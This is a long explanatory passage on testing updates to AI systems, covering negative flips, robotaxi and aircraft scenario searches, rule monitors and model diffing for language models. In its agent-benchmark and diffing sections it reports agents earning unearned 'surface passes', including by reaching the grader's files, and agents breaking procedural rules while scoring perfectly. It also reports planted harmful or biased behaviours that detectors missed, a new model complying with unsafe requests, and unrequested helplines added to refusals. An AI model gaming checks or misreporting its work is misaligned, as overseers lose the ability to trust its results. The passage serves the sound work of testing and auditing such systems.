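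Many developers use a language model as the judge because it can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but the judge then needs testing too. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used successive models to grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, and compared the grades with people's. With the same instructions for both models, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement with people from 55.8 to 35.6 percent on one set of queries. Under a different set of instructions, the same replacement raised agreement from 39.0 to 45.1 percent.

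An operator who updates the judge along with the system can't tell which update changed the pass rate. It is safer to use the same judge for both versions and to check any replacement judge against human judgments before using it.

### Counting what an update breaks

Even with a reliable oracle, a total score can hide regressions because an update usually fixes some cases and breaks others. Suppose a suite has 1,000 cases. The old version gets 900 right and the new one 920:

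| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises by 2 points because the update fixes 60 cases and breaks 40. Each of the broken cases is a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong:

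40 / 1,000 = 4%.

Backward compatibility is the share of the old version's correct cases that stay correct:

860 / 900 = 95.6%.

Some researchers calculate the negative flip rate by dividing the broken cases by the 900 that the old version got right, instead of by all 1,000, which here gives 4.4 percent. The two rates differ more when the old version was wrong more often. Accuracy alone doesn't determine either rate, because scores of 900 and 920 are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 80 broken cases.

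Which cases broke also matters. If the 40 are scattered across the suite, many of them may be noise. If 30 of them come from the suite's 50 school bus scenes, the new version probably treats school buses differently. *CASPER* (2026) describes a way to apply regression tests to groups of related cases, on the grounds that one case is too fine a unit and the whole suite too coarse. Grouping is especially useful for finding tactics, because a tactic recurs and the test failures it causes should cluster in similar situations.

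Researchers began measuring compatibility partly because of its effect on people. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argued that a more accurate system can make a human-machine team perform worse if it makes mistakes where the person has learned to trust it. They tested this with a web game, also described in their paper *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Paid online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from a program called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead pay for a perfect answer, which left a net reward of zero.

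Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so a worker who always accepted its answers would break even on average. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. Workers did better when the update introduced no new errors. When it made Marvin fail on objects it used to get right, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had received no update, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

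Those workers approved each decision, which nobody does for a robotaxi. But remote assistants and safety drivers also learn from experience to recognize when a system needs help, and an update can make that experience misleading.

Bansal and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The updated classifiers performed better overall, but backward compatibility was only 40 to 76 percent. The team proposed adding a penalty for new errors to the training objective, which let developers trade some accuracy for compatibility.

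*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studied the same problem in image recognition. It compared two networks with the same design and training images but different random starting values. Each was right on 78.3 percent of the test images, yet the two differed on 10.4 percent of them. If half of those differences were negative flips, where the old network was right and the new one is wrong, replacing one network with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2 percent of the images without changing accuracy.

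Yan and colleagues' remedy, focal distillation, trains the new network partly to imitate the old one's outputs, with six times as much weight on images the old network got right. In one experiment, it reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 percent, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29 to 30.47 percent. It helped much less when the update also added new classes of object, reducing the negative flip rate from 8.05 to 7.07 percent. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) presents a later method for that case, though the new network may learn the added classes less well. Imitating the old version might also discourage new tactics, but Yan and colleagues measured only labels on single images.

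### Regressions in recent language models

An update can raise a language model's average accuracy and still break answers that the old version got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined five updates to small open models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points, but on one set of programming problems each update broke 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 solutions that the old version had got right. The researchers tried to predict which answers would break from signals such as the new model's confidence or how far its output had moved from the old model's. No signal worked best across all tasks and updates.

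Sending the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old model produced a clear gain, of 1.8 points, for only one of the three updates described in most detail. The gains were limited because the old model also gets wrong some requests that the new one has learned to handle. An operator can't yet use these risk signals in place of running the regression tests.

Regression rates varied widely in the grading experiment by Yu and colleagues. Under one set of instructions, 2.3 percent of grades changed from correct to wrong in the move from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, compared with 28.0 percent in the move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. The paper describes the 28 percent as a share of the old model's correct grades, but the numbers fit only if it is a share of all grades, because accuracy fell by about 21 points and 28 percent of the roughly 58 percent that had been correct is only about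 16 points. The update therefore made nearly half of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades wrong.

Rolling back an update also causes regressions. Upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 broke 6.7 percent of grades, while going back broke 21.8 percent, because reverting lost most of what the upgrade had fixed.

Some apparent regressions are due to chance. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran 2,000 questions ten times each on two pairs of small models. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3. Of the 952 questions on which a change was measurable, Llama 3.1 did better on 321 and worse on 270 by more than a statistical threshold. To see how many changes chance alone could produce, Cacioli repeatedly shuffled the version labels, and 95 percent of the shuffles gave at most 229 changes in either direction. Some of the Llama deteriorations are therefore probably real. The other pair, Qwen 2.5 and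 Qwen 3, had 254 deteriorations, fewer than the 299 that chance could produce.

For the Llama pair, running each question once missed 179 of the 425 questions that had changed reliably, or 42 percent. It also flagged 329 questions as changed, 83 of which had not changed reliably.

### Why a suite can pass while a new tactic appears

All these measurements cover only stored cases with expected answers. A suite built from past failures has no test for a tactic that no version has used before, so its negative flip rate can be zero while the tactic spreads through the fleet. In Waymo's case, the tests may have missed only what the car did after stopping for the bus.

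Pass criteria also tend to check results and ignore methods. If a robotaxi test checks only that the passenger arrives promptly and without a collision, a car that stops in a bus lane can still pass. The same thing happens with software agents. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 555 tasks in business software, grading only the final reply overstated four systems' success by 10.5 to 11.0 points compared with grading that also checked the agents' actions and the final state of the software.

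*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examines runs in which agents earned a perfect score for the final database and final message. In many of them, the agent broke procedural rules. In 128 of 140 Claude runs, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the rules forbade. In 11 instances, an agent skipped the required calculator and did the arithmetic in its reply. Most of these violations are minor, but a test that misses them would also miss a serious violation that left the final database looking the same.

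*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) calls a run a "surface pass" if it earns full credit, regardless of how the agent did it. Its method for finding unearned passes first scans the record for signs such as access to the grader's files, then has language-model judges examine the run.

Checking methods would close part of this gap, but it makes the oracle problem harder because somebody has to decide which methods are acceptable. Judgments of method are also less consistent than judgments of outcome. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), automatic graders agreed with people less about an agent's process than about its result in all three settings. The easiest rules to check first are those that are already explicit, such as a ban on stopping in bus lanes.

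Developers may also tune a system to its suite. They see which tests fail, change the system and try again, and this can happen without any intention to cheat. Suppose a faulty version has a 10 percent chance of passing the suite by luck. If the developer tries 20 variants with the same fault, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

An operator can make it harder for the developer to tune a system to the regression tests by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them from time to time. Someone still has to write pass criteria for the secret scenarios, so they help more against tuning than against a tactic nobody has imagined.

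### Adding incidents from the field

Engineers maintaining a good regression suite add a test each time the operator discovers a new tactic in service, so that tactic should not get through again unnoticed. This is one of the best uses of an incident report. For example, a test of whether a car stays behind a stopped school bus would be valuable for every later Waymo release.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes how to turn an incident into a regression test by recording an agent's run at the points where unpredictable information enters, such as a model's reply or a tool's result. Engineers can then replay some of those points from the record while new code handles the rest. For six recorded failures, the tests failed on faulty code and passed on repaired code and code with harmless changes. The experiment used simulated model calls, so it shows more about changes to the surrounding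 code than about a new model. If a new model takes a different action at step two, the recorded result for step three may no longer apply.

A replay of one incident is also a narrow test, because a developer could fix that exact scene and leave the cause in place. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) turns one failure of driving software into a family of scenes that vary the weather, routes or road users but keep the same cause. In one example, the car hit another road user whose position conflicted with its route. A language model given only the failure label produced a scene in which the car ran a red light, while one also given a description of the cause produced another collision of the same kind.

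Across the whole experiment, the share of scenes that strictly preserved the cause was 6.7 points higher when the cause was described, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.104). When the researchers included borderline cases, the difference was 10.6 points and statistically significant. All the original failures came from simulation, so it is still unclear how well the method works on incidents from real roads, where the cause may be harder to establish.

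Adding tests after incidents helps most with tactics that return. It can't protect the people affected the first time, and it doesn't help until somebody recognizes the tactic and its cause, which took Waymo weeks. The suite also gets more expensive to run as it grows. At 100 runs per scenario and Bhardwaj's prices, 500 scenarios would cost $250,000 to $750,000 per update, so an operator would have to run fewer repeats or drop old tests, perhaps including one for a fault that later comes back.

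### Checking an upgrade against observed use

An older technique from software engineering finds some gaps in a test suite before an incident exposes them. McCamant and Ernst's *Predicting Problems Caused by Component Upgrades* describes it for a program that uses an outside vendor's component. The user records how the old component behaves in the program, and the vendor records how the new one behaves under the vendor's own tests. A tool called Daikon turns each record into a list of properties that always held, such as "the first number is smaller than the second," and another tool compares the lists.

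Write Pre for the properties of what goes into the component and Post for those of what comes out. The upgrade passes if

(Pre_app ⇒ Pre_test) and (Pre_app ∧ Post_test ⇒ Post_app),

where "app" means the old component in the user's program and "test" means the new one under the vendor's tests. In words, the vendor must have tested the kinds of input the program uses, and the new component's results must have the properties that the program has been getting.

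In one example, a component swaps two numbers in a list. The new version works when the numbers are in different positions but replaces a number with zero if asked to swap it with itself. The vendor's tests never tried that case. An upgrade-checking tool approves the new version for bubble sort, a sorting program that swaps only neighbors. Another sorting program, selection sort, sometimes swaps a number with itself, so the tool rejects the upgrade there without anyone having to foresee the danger or write a test for it.

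The method suits an operator that does not build its own system, since the operator knows how the system is used and the developer knows what the tests covered. They could exchange summaries without sharing all their logs or code. For example, a robotaxi operator's summary might show that its cars often wait beside school buses in moving traffic, and the developer's might show that no test continued after the car stopped.

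A person still has to interpret the warnings. When McCamant and Ernst tried the method on modules for the programming language Perl, it flagged three upgrades as unsafe, all at least partly because of bugs in the older version. In one case, the old module treated 1.67 and 1.75 as equal, while the new one correctly ranked 1.67 lower. They also said false alarms were the main challenge in applying the method to a large library of C functions.

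Driving would be harder still, because Daikon looks for simple relations among a program's variables, and a camera image has no variable for "school bus with its stop arm out." Engineers would have to decide which features of a scene to record, and a record of the car's speed and position without the stop arm would miss the change in Waymo's August release.

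## How can two versions of a driving or flying system be compared?

In a behavioral diff, testers run the old and new versions in the same situations, look for places where the two act differently, and only then decide whether each difference is acceptable. For a regression test, they must define the right answer before running it. A behavioral diff can therefore reveal a new tactic that they have no test for, provided that the tactic occurs in the situations they compare.

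For a car or an aircraft, the comparison has four steps:

1. Start both versions in the same simulated scene with the same random seed, the number from which a simulator generates chance events such as gusts of wind and sensor noise.
2. Find the first moment at which their actions differ by more than a set tolerance, and record what each version does next.
3. Group similar differences, so that people can review a few dozen patterns instead of thousands of runs.
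4. Have people judge each group against the operator's rules, the law and the approved design.

### Separating the update from chance

Two runs with the same seed can still differ, as Abbas and Seraj found when they edited the weights of a model that controls a robot arm (*Distilling Instructions into Weights*, 2026). When told to put a cube and then a banana in a bowl, the original model often dropped the cube on the way. On 128 simulated starts not used to develop the edit, the edit raised successes from 27 to 106, fixing 81 failed runs and breaking 2 successful ones.

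On another task, putting butter on a raisin box, the original model succeeded in 14 of 16 runs and the edited model in 10. When Abbas and Seraj reran the original from the same 16 starts, it succeeded only 8 times, so the edited model's lower score in the first comparison is not clear evidence that the edit did damage. Across their comparisons, rerunning unchanged weights flipped about a third of the paired outcomes.

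Driving simulators can also give different results when the same test is repeated. In CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, pedestrians move randomly even when the seed is the same, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025). *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 30 runs of the same simulation gave varying results even without sensor noise. The simulator consisted of several programs running side by side, so small variations in computing time affected the outcome.

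Testers should therefore run the old version twice and the new version once. The differences between the old version's two sets of results show how much variation to expect without an update. If a change breaks as many runs as it fixes, and results differ about as often as they do between the old version's two sets, the difference is probably noise. The cube edit fixed 81 runs and broke 2, so its effect is clearly not noise.

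### Replaying logs and simulating the consequences

In the easiest comparison, called open-loop, testers feed sensor data recorded on real trips to both versions and compare the actions each would take. The results are repeatable, and testers don't have to build a simulated environment. But the recording doesn't change in response to what the new version does.

Suppose a log shows the old version waiting 20 seconds behind a school bus. Given the same log, the new version commands the car to drive on after only 8 seconds. The rest of the log still shows the car waiting, because it was recorded under the old version's control. The replay therefore reveals that the two versions disagree, but it can't show whether the new version would have passed the bus or stopped again after a meter.

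Small differences also accumulate on a real road but not in a replay. If the new version steers 2 centimeters further left than the old one every tenth of a second, and nothing corrects the drift, the car is a meter off course after five seconds. In the replay, each frame puts the car back where the old version had it, so the difference never exceeds 2 centimeters. *LaWanle* (2026) describes a similar problem in models trained to imitate human drivers, whose errors compound once the car leaves the situations the humans encountered. Replay also can't show what the new version does in places where the old version never went. If the new version has started dropping off passengers in bus lanes, replaying logs from cars that stayed out of those lanes won't show it.

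A closed-loop test avoids these problems by simulating the consequences of each action. Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank systems quite differently. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for driving models on both. Among seven models, the distance between the planned path and the recorded one did not reliably predict closed-loop performance. The model with the smallest distance had the second-worst closed-loop driving score.

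A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, also scores collisions, staying on the road and progress. Its ranking of eight models agreed well with the closed-loop ranking (correlation 0.90, where 1 means the same order). However, SafeDrive, which had the best collision score, fell from third place to fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving, which the closed-loop test penalized as too slow.

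That correlation is encouraging for average quality, but it is weak evidence about a rare tactic. NAVSIM scores a single planned path of four seconds, which may end well before a car that has stopped for a bus drives on. The benchmark also replays other road users' recorded movements whatever the tested car does. *DriveE2E* (2025) lets the tested car move freely and gives it simulated camera views, but the surrounding traffic still follows recorded paths. If the new version brakes where the old one kept going, a recorded car behind it may drive into it.

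Replay is still useful for screening. An operator can run millions of recorded miles through both versions, mark the moments where their commands differ, and start closed-loop simulations from those moments. This focuses the resource-intensive simulations on known differences, but the operator also needs new scenes to cover places the old version avoided.

### Ranking disagreements by where they lead

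Two versions of a retrained driving model may disagree thousands of times an hour, mostly over unimportant differences such as how widely to pass a parked van. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) describes a way to find the disagreements that matter. One agent, the leader, acts while the program checks what the other would do in each state. Wherever their choices differ, the program follows the second agent for a few steps, saves the result and returns to the point of disagreement. It then repeats the process with the roles reversed, because the leader determines which states the pair reaches.

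The importance of a disagreement is

Im = |V(s₁) − V(s₂)|,

where s₁ and s₂ are the states that the two agents have reached after the same number of steps. V adds together both agents' estimates of how good a state is, scaled so that neither agent's numbers dominate. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, and both end up in the same place, the importance is zero. It is large if one reaches a state that both rate highly and the other reaches one that both rate poorly.

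Amitai and Amir tested whether clips of the top five disagreements between two agents helped people identify the better one. In one study, 74 paid online workers watched agents play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The three agents averaged about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. For all three pairs, people who saw the disagreement clips identified the better agent more often than people who saw separate highlights of each agent.

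The second study is closer to the problem of updates, because its agents drove on a simulated highway and differed in what their training rewarded. The 45 participants judged which agent gave more priority to, for example, speed or distance from other cars. Their judgments were significantly better with the disagreement clips for one pair of agents. Most of that advantage came from a single question, where the rival method's clips happened to show one car only in the bottom lane. The clips therefore help people see differences, but the evidence that they convey an agent's priorities is weaker.

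The ranking is also less useful for finding unsanctioned tactics because it relies on the agents' own values. If neither version lost reward in training for passing an extended stop arm, the formula would reflect only the time saved and might rank the pass below a clumsy lane change. An operator can keep the branching procedure and replace V with its own measure, such as distance from pedestrians or the number of rules broken.

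### Searching for scenes where only the new version fails

Ranking applies to disagreements that testers have already found. When failures are very rare, testers may need a program to search for them. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes one built to compare TCAS, the system then in service, with ACAS X, a prototype of its replacement. Both systems warn pilots of a possible collision and advise them to climb or descend. Pilots carry out the advice, so neither system is autonomous, but the method would work the same way for a fielded autonomous system.

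The program runs two simulators in parallel, one with each system, and feeds both the same seeds. The seeds control how the simulated pilots fly when they have no advice to follow. Over many attempts, the program learns which sequences of seeds produce a high score:

score = r_new − r_old + log p_new + log p_old.

Here r is a fixed bonus if the run ends in a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Otherwise, r is the negative of the closest distance between the aircraft. The score is therefore highest when the aircraft nearly collide under the new system and stay far apart under the old one. The last two terms measure how probable each run is, which steers the program toward plausible flying.

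Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting encounters and kept the ten highest-scoring runs from each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 contained a near collision that happened under ACAS X but not under TCAS, and these came from 10 starting encounters. With the roles reversed, the search found 39 near collisions that happened only under TCAS, from 22 starting encounters.

These counts are not accident rates, because the program was designed to cause failures. Separate studies of large sets of simulated encounters found that ACAS X made near collisions 17 to 54 percent less likely. The search is useful for finding the exceptions. In one, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second toward another in level flight. TCAS warned both pilots early enough, but ACAS X did not. ACAS X tends to alert later, which avoids many unnecessary warnings but can leave too little time when an aircraft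 is climbing or descending fast.

Random testing would probably have missed such cases. When Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X alone, giving their search and random sampling the same computing time, random sampling found no near collisions.

In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared InterFuser, a driving program, with an updated version that they had retrained on additional data. Their pass criteria were metamorphic relations, such as the expectation that a car slows down when rain or a pedestrian is added to a scene. Their tool, CoCoMagic, looked for scenes in which one version broke such a relation much more than the other.

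In one scene the search found, a pedestrian stood on a crosswalk in the rain. The original version stopped at a safe distance, but the retrained one kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian. Each search used 500 simulations and took about seven and a half hours, so it could run overnight. The differences it found were on average 40 percent larger than those found by random search.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues also tested a more realistic search, which started from about 800 recorded scenes and penalized departures from them. Its results were 47 percent closer to the recordings, but it found 34 percent fewer distinct differences, and their average severity was 35 percent lower. An operator with enough computing time could run both kinds of search, using the realistic one to decide what to fix first and the less constrained one to look for unexpected differences.

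The Department of Defense recommends a related technique, automated outlier search and boundary testing, in section 5.4.5 of its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). The outlier search flags results far from the usual range, for instance by counting how many standard deviations they lie from the mean. The boundary search looks for conditions where a small change produces a large change in behavior. Testers can then concentrate expensive real-world trials on those conditions.

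The guidebook describes this for one system, but testers could run it on both versions and compare the boundaries. If the old version of a drone abandons a landing when the wind exceeds 12 meters per second, and the new one does so only above 15, the two will differ almost only in winds between 12 and 15. To find outliers, the tester should compare the new version's runs with the old version's usual range, because a tactic that the new version uses all the time would not be an outlier among its own runs.

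### Checking written rules over a whole run

Neither a ranking nor a search has to know the traffic laws. A rule monitor does. It is a program that reads the record of a run and checks whether the system obeyed a written rule at every moment. Engineers often write these rules in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits to ordinary logic. *ProbGuard* (2025) gives the example of a car that must start within 100 time units once the light is green and the way is clear. In simplified notation:

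G((green ∧ clear) ⇒ F[0,100] moving).

G means "at every moment," and F[0,100] means "at some moment within the next 100 time units." A simpler rule is that a car that has stopped for a school bus must stay stopped until the bus folds its stop arm. Let w be true during that period, and let v be the car's speed. The rule is then G(w ⇒ v = 0). A car breaks this rule if it waits ten seconds and then drives on while the arm is still out, even if nobody is hurt and the trip ends on time.

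The checks take little computing time. *MakSafe* (2026) reports tens of microseconds for each one. At 50 microseconds each, checking 100 rules ten times a second would take about three minutes of computing per hour of driving.

Rules differ in importance, so *ScenicRules* (2026) arranges them in a ranked rulebook and gives each a weight. In its example, a run with a collision (weight 8) and too little clearance on the right (weight 1) has an error value of 9. These totals help compare the severity of two runs, but a comparison of versions should also list each rule separately, because the total can fall even when violations of an important rule increase. For example, an update that eliminates 100 clearance violations and adds seven violations of a rule with weight 8 lowers the total by 44.

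Monitors work particularly well in simulation because the stop arm's exact position is known. On a real road, the monitor may have to rely on what the car's own cameras detected, and the car may be misbehaving because it didn't detect the arm. A monitor also can't flag a tactic that no written rule covers. It is best to run monitors on every simulated trip and use the other two methods to find differences that the rules don't cover.

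### A worked example with operating states

Testers can divide behavior into operating states and count how often each version moves from one state to another. Comparing the resulting state transition matrices can reveal a new tactic even when nobody has written a rule against it.

In an invented example, a robotaxi meets a stopped school bus in 2,000 paired simulations. Each cell below gives the old version's count, then the new version's.

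| From | To stopped for bus | To driving on, arm folded | To driving on, arm extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching bus | 2,000 / 2,000 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Stopped for bus | – | 2,000 / 1,993 | 0 / 7 |

The top row is identical, so a test that ended when the car stopped would find nothing. In the bottom row, the new version makes a move that the old one never made, in 0.35 percent of runs. If the versions were really alike, each of the seven events would have been equally likely to occur in an old run or a new one. The probability that all seven would fall on the new side is

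(1/2)⁷ = 1/128 ≈ 0.8%.

That is good evidence if the testers were already watching this move, but weaker if they noticed it while scanning a large matrix. Fifteen operating states allow 210 moves, and if each had a 0.8 percent chance of a false alarm, one or two would look this suspicious by luck. The testers should therefore repeat the comparison on fresh seeds and count only the suspicious move, much as Abbas and Seraj confirmed their edit on starts they had held back. The number of runs they need depends on how rare the tactic is.

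The result also depends on how the testers defined the states. If they had used a single state called "driving on," the bottom row would have shown 2,000 for both versions, and the comparison would not have revealed the tactic. Testers should at least define separate states for conditions that the law treats differently, such as an extended arm and a folded one.

### From differences to tactics

Seven runs are few enough to watch. For a larger set of 1,967 scenes in which the two InterFuser versions differed, Yousefizadeh and colleagues used a method called RuleFit to summarize the differences. It produced at most 30 short rules that together covered every scene. One rule described scenes with vehicles on the left moving at fairly steady speeds and fixed obstacles ahead or to the right. These conditions applied to 5.74 percent of the scenes, and the retrained version did moderately better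 in them.

Four industry experts rated the ten most important rules, giving them an average of 4.0 out of 5 for ease of understanding and 3.8 for usefulness in deciding what to test. The panel was small, but the ratings suggest that engineers could work with such a list.

These rules describe the scene but not what the car did in it. A car might swerve around the obstacles in one run and mount the curb in another, and both runs would fall under the same rule. Grouping runs by both the scene and the change of operating state, then showing reviewers several clips from each group, would be better. Reviewers should not know which version produced each clip, since a team waiting to release an update has a reason to prefer the new one. Groups that the written rules don't cover go to whoever has the authority to extend the rules.

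### When the simulator is wrong

Comparing versions in simulation can reveal a tactic only if the simulator contains whatever triggers it. If Waymo's cars drove past school buses because of how they interpreted surrounding traffic, a simulated bus on an empty street might never have reproduced the behavior. Running more seeds would not help, because every run would lack that traffic. Operators can reduce this risk by building scenes from recent trips and adding new kinds of road user as they appear, but they can't add a trigger that nobody has recognized.

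A simulator can also create differences that would not occur on the road. *RECAST* (2026) reports tests of one unchanged driving planner in which other vehicles cut in front, approached from the opposite direction or stood still. The outcomes varied with the method used to draw the vehicles, even though their positions were set in the same way each time. If a new version behaves oddly in one simulator, testers should try the scene in another, or on a closed track, before blaming the update.

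Other road users are harder to simulate than roads. In a survey reported in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), 29.73 percent of participants stressed the lack of dynamic simulation. Lee and colleagues assumed that pilots always follow advice after a fixed delay, and their simulator left out the earlier traffic alerts that make real pilots more careful. They therefore judged some of the near collisions they found to be even less likely than their model implied.

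Scripted road users can also cause a test to miss the encounter it was designed to create. Suppose a cyclist is programmed to cross ten seconds into the scene, just as the old version reaches the junction. A slower new version arrives after the cyclist has gone, so it passes the test without having to respond to the cyclist. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this closed-loop drift and proposes adjusting the other road users during the run to preserve the intended encounter. Both versions then face the encounter, but the traffic is no longer identical, so part of any difference between them may come from the adjustment. Testers could run the scene with and without the adjustment and trust a difference more if it appears in both.

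Military simulations must also account for an enemy who is trying to make the system fail. A scripted opponent won't learn to exploit a new behavior in the updated system, and no log contains a real enemy's response to it. The best available substitute for a real enemy is probably a set of dissimilar simulated opponents, including some trained specifically to beat the new version.

### When the update is supposed to change behavior

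Even with a perfect simulator, reviewers would have too many differences to examine. If an update is meant to improve merging, the two versions will differ at almost every merge. Suppose a comparison yields 10,000 differences, of which seven involve a new unsanctioned tactic. A reviewer who watches 100 differences chosen at random has only about a 7 percent chance of seeing any of the seven.

Before the comparison, the developer can list where and how the update should change behavior. Reviewers can then start with differences the list doesn't predict, such as a change in what the car does behind a stopped bus after an update to merging. They should also check the predicted differences, because a car that merges faster, as intended, may do so by forcing other drivers to brake. Rule monitors and a count of hard braking by nearby cars would find more of these problems than viewing scenes at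 random. If the update has several parts, the developer can rerun suspicious scenes with one part switched off at a time to learn which part or combination produces the behavior.

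## How can two versions of a language model be compared for behavior nobody thought to test?

A language model accepts any text, and no set of prompts comes close to covering what it will receive from users, web pages and databases. Testers comparing two versions of a driving system in a simulator can at least list the roads, weather and traffic that both should face, because the simulator limits what the car can meet.

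Language models now also act as agents, choosing a tool such as a browser or a database at each step. An operator can often replace the model behind an agent by changing one line in a settings file, and this can change every decision the agent makes afterward.

Researchers call the search for unanticipated changes between versions "model diffing". Some methods need only the two models' answers, which anyone with an account can collect. Others need the weights or the scores a model gives each possible next word, which developers of commercial models usually keep private.

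### Describing the differences between paired answers

The simplest approach is to send both versions the same prompts and have another model list how the answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, built a pipeline of this kind:

1. Both versions answer 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
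2. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and lists the differences.
3. A program groups similar differences, and Gemini condenses each group into a hypothesis, such as "the new version gives shorter answers." The program discards a group if less than 65 percent of its differences point to the same version.
4. A judge model checks each hypothesis on 500 fresh prompts, without knowing which version wrote which answer.

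The fresh prompts matter because a model asked to list differences will nearly always produce some, even if they are due to chance.

Kempf and colleagues score each hypothesis in two ways. Its frequency, f, is the share of prompts on which the judge finds the behavior at all. Its accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the judge picks the version that the hypothesis predicts, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. A composite score like those in earlier work would be

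f × (2 × accuracy − 1).

A behavior that appears on 10 percent of prompts, always in the predicted version, scores 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1. A behavior that appears on every prompt, but in the predicted version only 55 percent of the time, also scores 1 × (1.1 − 1) = 0.1. An operator looking for a new tactic would care far more about the first behavior, which is rare but clearly separates the versions, so it helps to keep frequency and accuracy as separate numbers.

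The study compared this pipeline with one based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. The autoencoder analyzes the activity of a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, as it processes the answers, so the second pipeline also needs only the outputs of the versions being compared. It selects features that are active more often on one version's answers than on the other's. Across three pairs of models, the two pipelines had similar accuracy and frequency. The autoencoder tended to pick out details, such as more pipe and hyphen characters, where the describing model identified more use of tables.

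In one pair, the new version was a copy of Qwen 2.5 7B that researchers had trained on risky financial advice, which can make a model give harmful advice on other subjects too. Both pipelines found the harmful advice. The hypothesis that the new version gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice applied to only 17 of the 500 fresh prompts (3.4 percent), but the judge picked the predicted version in all 17. If the versions were alike, the chance of that would be about 1 in 131,000.

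That hypothesis could still be overlooked in a long list. Three other models rated how interesting each finding was and gave it 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.33 for a hypothesis about invented facts. A list sorted by frequency would put it far below the observation that answers had become shorter, which applied to 82.6 percent of prompts. An operator should instead sort the hypotheses by whether the behavior would break a rule.

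A comparison of two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came closer to testing an ordinary update. The pipelines found changes that Google had not documented, and a direct count confirmed them. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 percent, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2 to 11.1 percent. But the describing model's hypotheses averaged 63 percent accuracy and the autoencoder's averaged 72 percent, compared with more than 87 percent on the specially trained models. Ordinary revisions are probably subtler than the changes researchers plant.

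### The planted behavior that both pipelines missed

For the remaining pair, researchers had trained a copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B to assume that the user is a woman, as it does when someone asks what to wear to a wedding. Neither pipeline detected the assumption, but both reported shorter and more repetitive answers, which were real side effects of the training.

To find out why, Kempf and colleagues had a model rate the 1,000 prompts by how likely they were to elicit the assumption that the user was female. Only 57 were suitable. The researchers drew 200 answers to each of these from both versions. Fewer than 7 percent of the answers assumed a female user, and the versions did not differ significantly. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave much the same result. The judge was also inconsistent: when two travel-guide answers recommended modest clothing "especially for women," it counted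 one as an assumption about the reader and the other as neutral.

Comparing two versions' answers can reveal only behavior that appears in those answers. Prompts from general chat are therefore a poor choice for testing an agent that handles overdue invoices, because they may not include any overdue invoices. They would have been better for detecting GPT-4o's flattery, which appeared in everyday conversations.

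### Letting an auditing agent write the prompts

A fixed set of prompts also can't be changed to follow up a clue. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built "diffing agents" to do this. In each investigation, an auditing model starts with a seed prompt and has up to ten turns. It writes its own prompts, collects up to five answers at a time from each version, and chooses its next prompts based on the results. The team instructed it to assume that the versions are identical unless the evidence is strong, and it may report that it found no difference. The team ran 50 investigations for each pair of models.

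Some of the findings concerned safety. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite sometimes complied with unsafe requests that Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite always refused. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to help with severe violence, it often added an unrequested suicide helpline, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. Other findings were mostly curiosities, such as Gemini 3 Flash's habit of naming the hero of a short story Elias Thorne. The team says its spot checks confirmed the differences.

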